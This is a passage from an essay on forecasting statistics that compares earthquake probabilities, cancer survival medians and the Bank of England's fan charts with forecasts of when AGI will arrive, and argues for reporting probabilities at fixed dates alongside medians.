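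The official figures are lower than 41%. For the 30 years from 2014, Field and colleagues give a 25% chance of a quake of magnitude 6.7 or more on the southern Hayward Fault, and 32% for the longer system that includes the Rodgers Creek Fault. Two of their choices affect the comparison with 41%. They count only quakes of that size or larger, and they give a fifth of the weight to the assumption that quakes strike at random.

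Passing the average date made little difference to the official probability. In 2008, the time since the last quake already equalled the average gap as then measured, and *2008 Bay Area Earthquake Probabilities* put the chance for the combined system at 31% over 30 years. The newest USGS estimate, reported by The Inertia, is 34.3%. A fault can be "due" for decades while the chance of a quake in the next 30 years stays below 50%.

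Whether the deadline is fixed or moving, which mattered for Karnofsky's 20-year forecast, makes a large difference here. USGS's *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999) gave a 70% chance of a magnitude 6.7 quake somewhere in the Bay Area before 2030. None has struck. If none does before 2027 and the risk is the same each year, the chance of one in the last three years is only about 11%, while the newest estimate for the next 30 years is 74.1%. Twenty-seven years without such a quake would not mean the forecast had failed, because on the same assumption it gave that outcome a 34% chance.

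USGS's *New Long-Term Earthquake Forecast for California* (2015) explains that thirty years suits homeowners because it is the typical length of a mortgage. Engineers need to know how much shaking a building must withstand, so the national hazard maps fix a probability and show the corresponding level of shaking. The American Geosciences Institute describes a map of the shaking that has a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded at each place over 50 years, and says that officials use such maps for building codes and insurance rates. These decisions rest on a probability over a fixed period, and the average interval between earthquakes is only one of the inputs.

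Engineers often express the same level of risk as a "return period", the average time between exceedances. For a probability p over T years, it is

−T / ln(1 − p).

USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201* converts a 10% chance in 50 years into a return period of 475 years, and a 2% chance into about 2,475 years. Both forms describe the same risk, but the return period makes it sound remote. Readers can also easily mistake a return period for a schedule, although "475-year" shaking has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 475 years.

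These levels came partly from precedent, not from cost-benefit analysis alone. *Different Probability Maps*, an archived USGS page, says that 10% in 50 years gave values similar to those California engineers were already using in the 1970s. That precedent worked poorly in the eastern United States, where large quakes are rarer and the same level produced designs that weren't tough enough to survive one.

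### Median survival and survival at five years

In July 1982 the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer. According to the medical literature, it was incurable, with a median survival of eight months after discovery. Gould guessed in *The Median Isn't the Message* (1985) that most people would read this as "I will probably be dead in eight months".

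Gould noticed that half of patients live longer than the median, and asked how much longer. Survival times, like arrival dates, have a firm limit only on the early side, so he expected a long tail on the late side, and he found one in the data. He was also young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early, and he would have excellent treatment, so he had reason to expect to outlive the median. He lived for another 20 years and, according to The Society Pages, died of a different cancer.

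His reasoning was sound, but his survival isn't evidence for it, since any distribution with a late tail will produce a few long survivors. He also pointed out that the eight-month median applied to conventional treatment, and he was about to receive an experimental one. In AI timeline terms, the median was a forecast conditional on conventional treatment, and he didn't meet that condition.

A median can hide most of what distinguishes two treatments. Suppose that under treatment A, half the surviving patients die each year. Treatment B cures a fifth of patients, but the rest die faster, and the median is one year for both:

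| Alive after | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 69% |
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 31% |
| 5 years | 3% | 21% |

A patient who hopes to see a young child start school should care much more about the last row than about the median. *Tumor Microenvironment Acidosis and Alkalization-Oriented Interventions in Advanced Solid Tumors*, a review of cancer treatment, notes that a therapy can produce many more long-term survivors while barely changing the median. It suggests also reporting survival at clinically meaningful times.

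Sometimes a fixed-time figure is less informative than a median. Papworth and Lloyd (1998), in *Cancer survival in the USA, 1973-1990*, argue that medians are better than five-year rates, especially for cancers with short survival. Suppose a drug doubles median survival from 4 months to 8, with a constant death rate in each case. Five-year survival rises from almost zero to about 0.5%, so a reader who saw only that figure would miss the improvement.

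Reporting both the median and the shares at the extremes avoids having to choose between them. *Clinical factors influencing long-term survival in a real-life cohort*, a Spanish study of 505 people with early-stage lung cancer, gives a median survival of 63.7 months and also reports that 8% died within a year and 6% lived for more than ten years.

### The Bank of England's most likely path

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts in 1996. Shaded bands spread out from a central path and could be wider on one side than the other. The underlying distribution consists of halves of two bell curves with different widths, joined at the peak.

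The Bank of England used the mode as its central forecast. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, worked out the path it thought most likely and then judged how large the risks were on either side. This is a practical way for nine people to agree on a forecast, because they can discuss one account of the economy before debating what might change it. *AI 2027* used a modal year for much the same reason.

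The drawback is that the central path can look reassuring even when the full distribution is worrying. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, which is the Bank's target, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point for the lower half-curve and 2 points for the upper. The median is then 2.6%, the mean is 2.8%, and there is a two-thirds chance that inflation exceeds the target. If the harm from missing the target grows with the square of the miss, the committee should try to bring the mean to 2%, as the loss-function argument implies, and let the mode fall below 2%.

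The Bank also published the other statistics. In the most likely path in its November 2023 Monetary Policy Report, inflation returned to 2% by the end of 2025 and then fell below it. The committee thought the risks were mainly of higher inflation, so the mean was higher, at 2.2% after two years and 1.9% after three. Someone who read only the most likely path would have seen a stronger case for cutting interest rates than someone who read the mean.

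In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting. He recommended dropping the fan charts and using alternative scenarios to explain the risks around the central forecast. The Bank's November 2024 report set out three cases for how quickly underlying inflation pressures might fade, and based its main projection on the second. Scenarios can show what might make the forecast wrong, which a fan chart's shaded bands cannot. But if they have no probabilities, a business can't use them to judge whether the risk of high inflation is above its own threshold for acting.

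### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

NASA's lesson about adding up tasks applies fully here because it is arithmetic. Suppose the ten-task project above is a set of safeguards begun at the start of 2027. Under the example distribution, a manager who plans on 50 months will put the chance that AGI comes first at about 26%. The project will take around 70 months, which makes the chance about 38%, so the plan would be far too optimistic even if the manager's AGI forecast were perfect.

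NASA's pooling doesn't apply to AI timelines. Savings on one spacecraft can pay for overruns on another because the two mostly go wrong for different reasons. If AGI arrived early, every unfinished safeguard would be late at once, and a reserve of money could not make up the lost time. There is also no reason to borrow the 70% figure, which is a compromise between overruns and idle money in a space agency's budget.

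Earthquake forecasting looks like the closest match to AI forecasting, since it also deals with rare events and relies partly on judgement. Field and colleagues combined 5,760 versions of their model, and set some of the weights after an informal poll at a review meeting. Across those versions, the chance of an earthquake on the Hayward and Rodgers Creek system ranges from 14% to 54%. They report the whole range but decline to call it a confidence interval, because their models don't include every possibility. AI forecasters could usefully do the same.

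Yet even for the Hayward Fault, forecasters have evidence of 12 large quakes in 1,900 years, while AGI has never arrived. A long quiet period also makes a quake more likely because strain builds up, whereas a long wait for AGI makes it less likely to arrive soon because the wait suggests that the problem is harder than it looked. In the example distribution, the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, if it hasn't already, falls from about 9% at the start of 2035 to about 7% at the start of 2047.

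Cancer statistics have an even firmer basis, because doctors can count the 20% of patients whom treatment B cures. A forecaster's 20% for "AGI never arrives" is a judgement about a single future. Both curves have the same shape, and reporting probabilities for fixed dates beside the median helps with both, but only the doctors can learn within a few years that their 20% should have been 10%.

All four fields also have agreed tests for the outcomes they study, but there is no agreed test for AGI. For example, seismometers can show whether an earthquake reached magnitude 6.7, and death certificates record the date of death.
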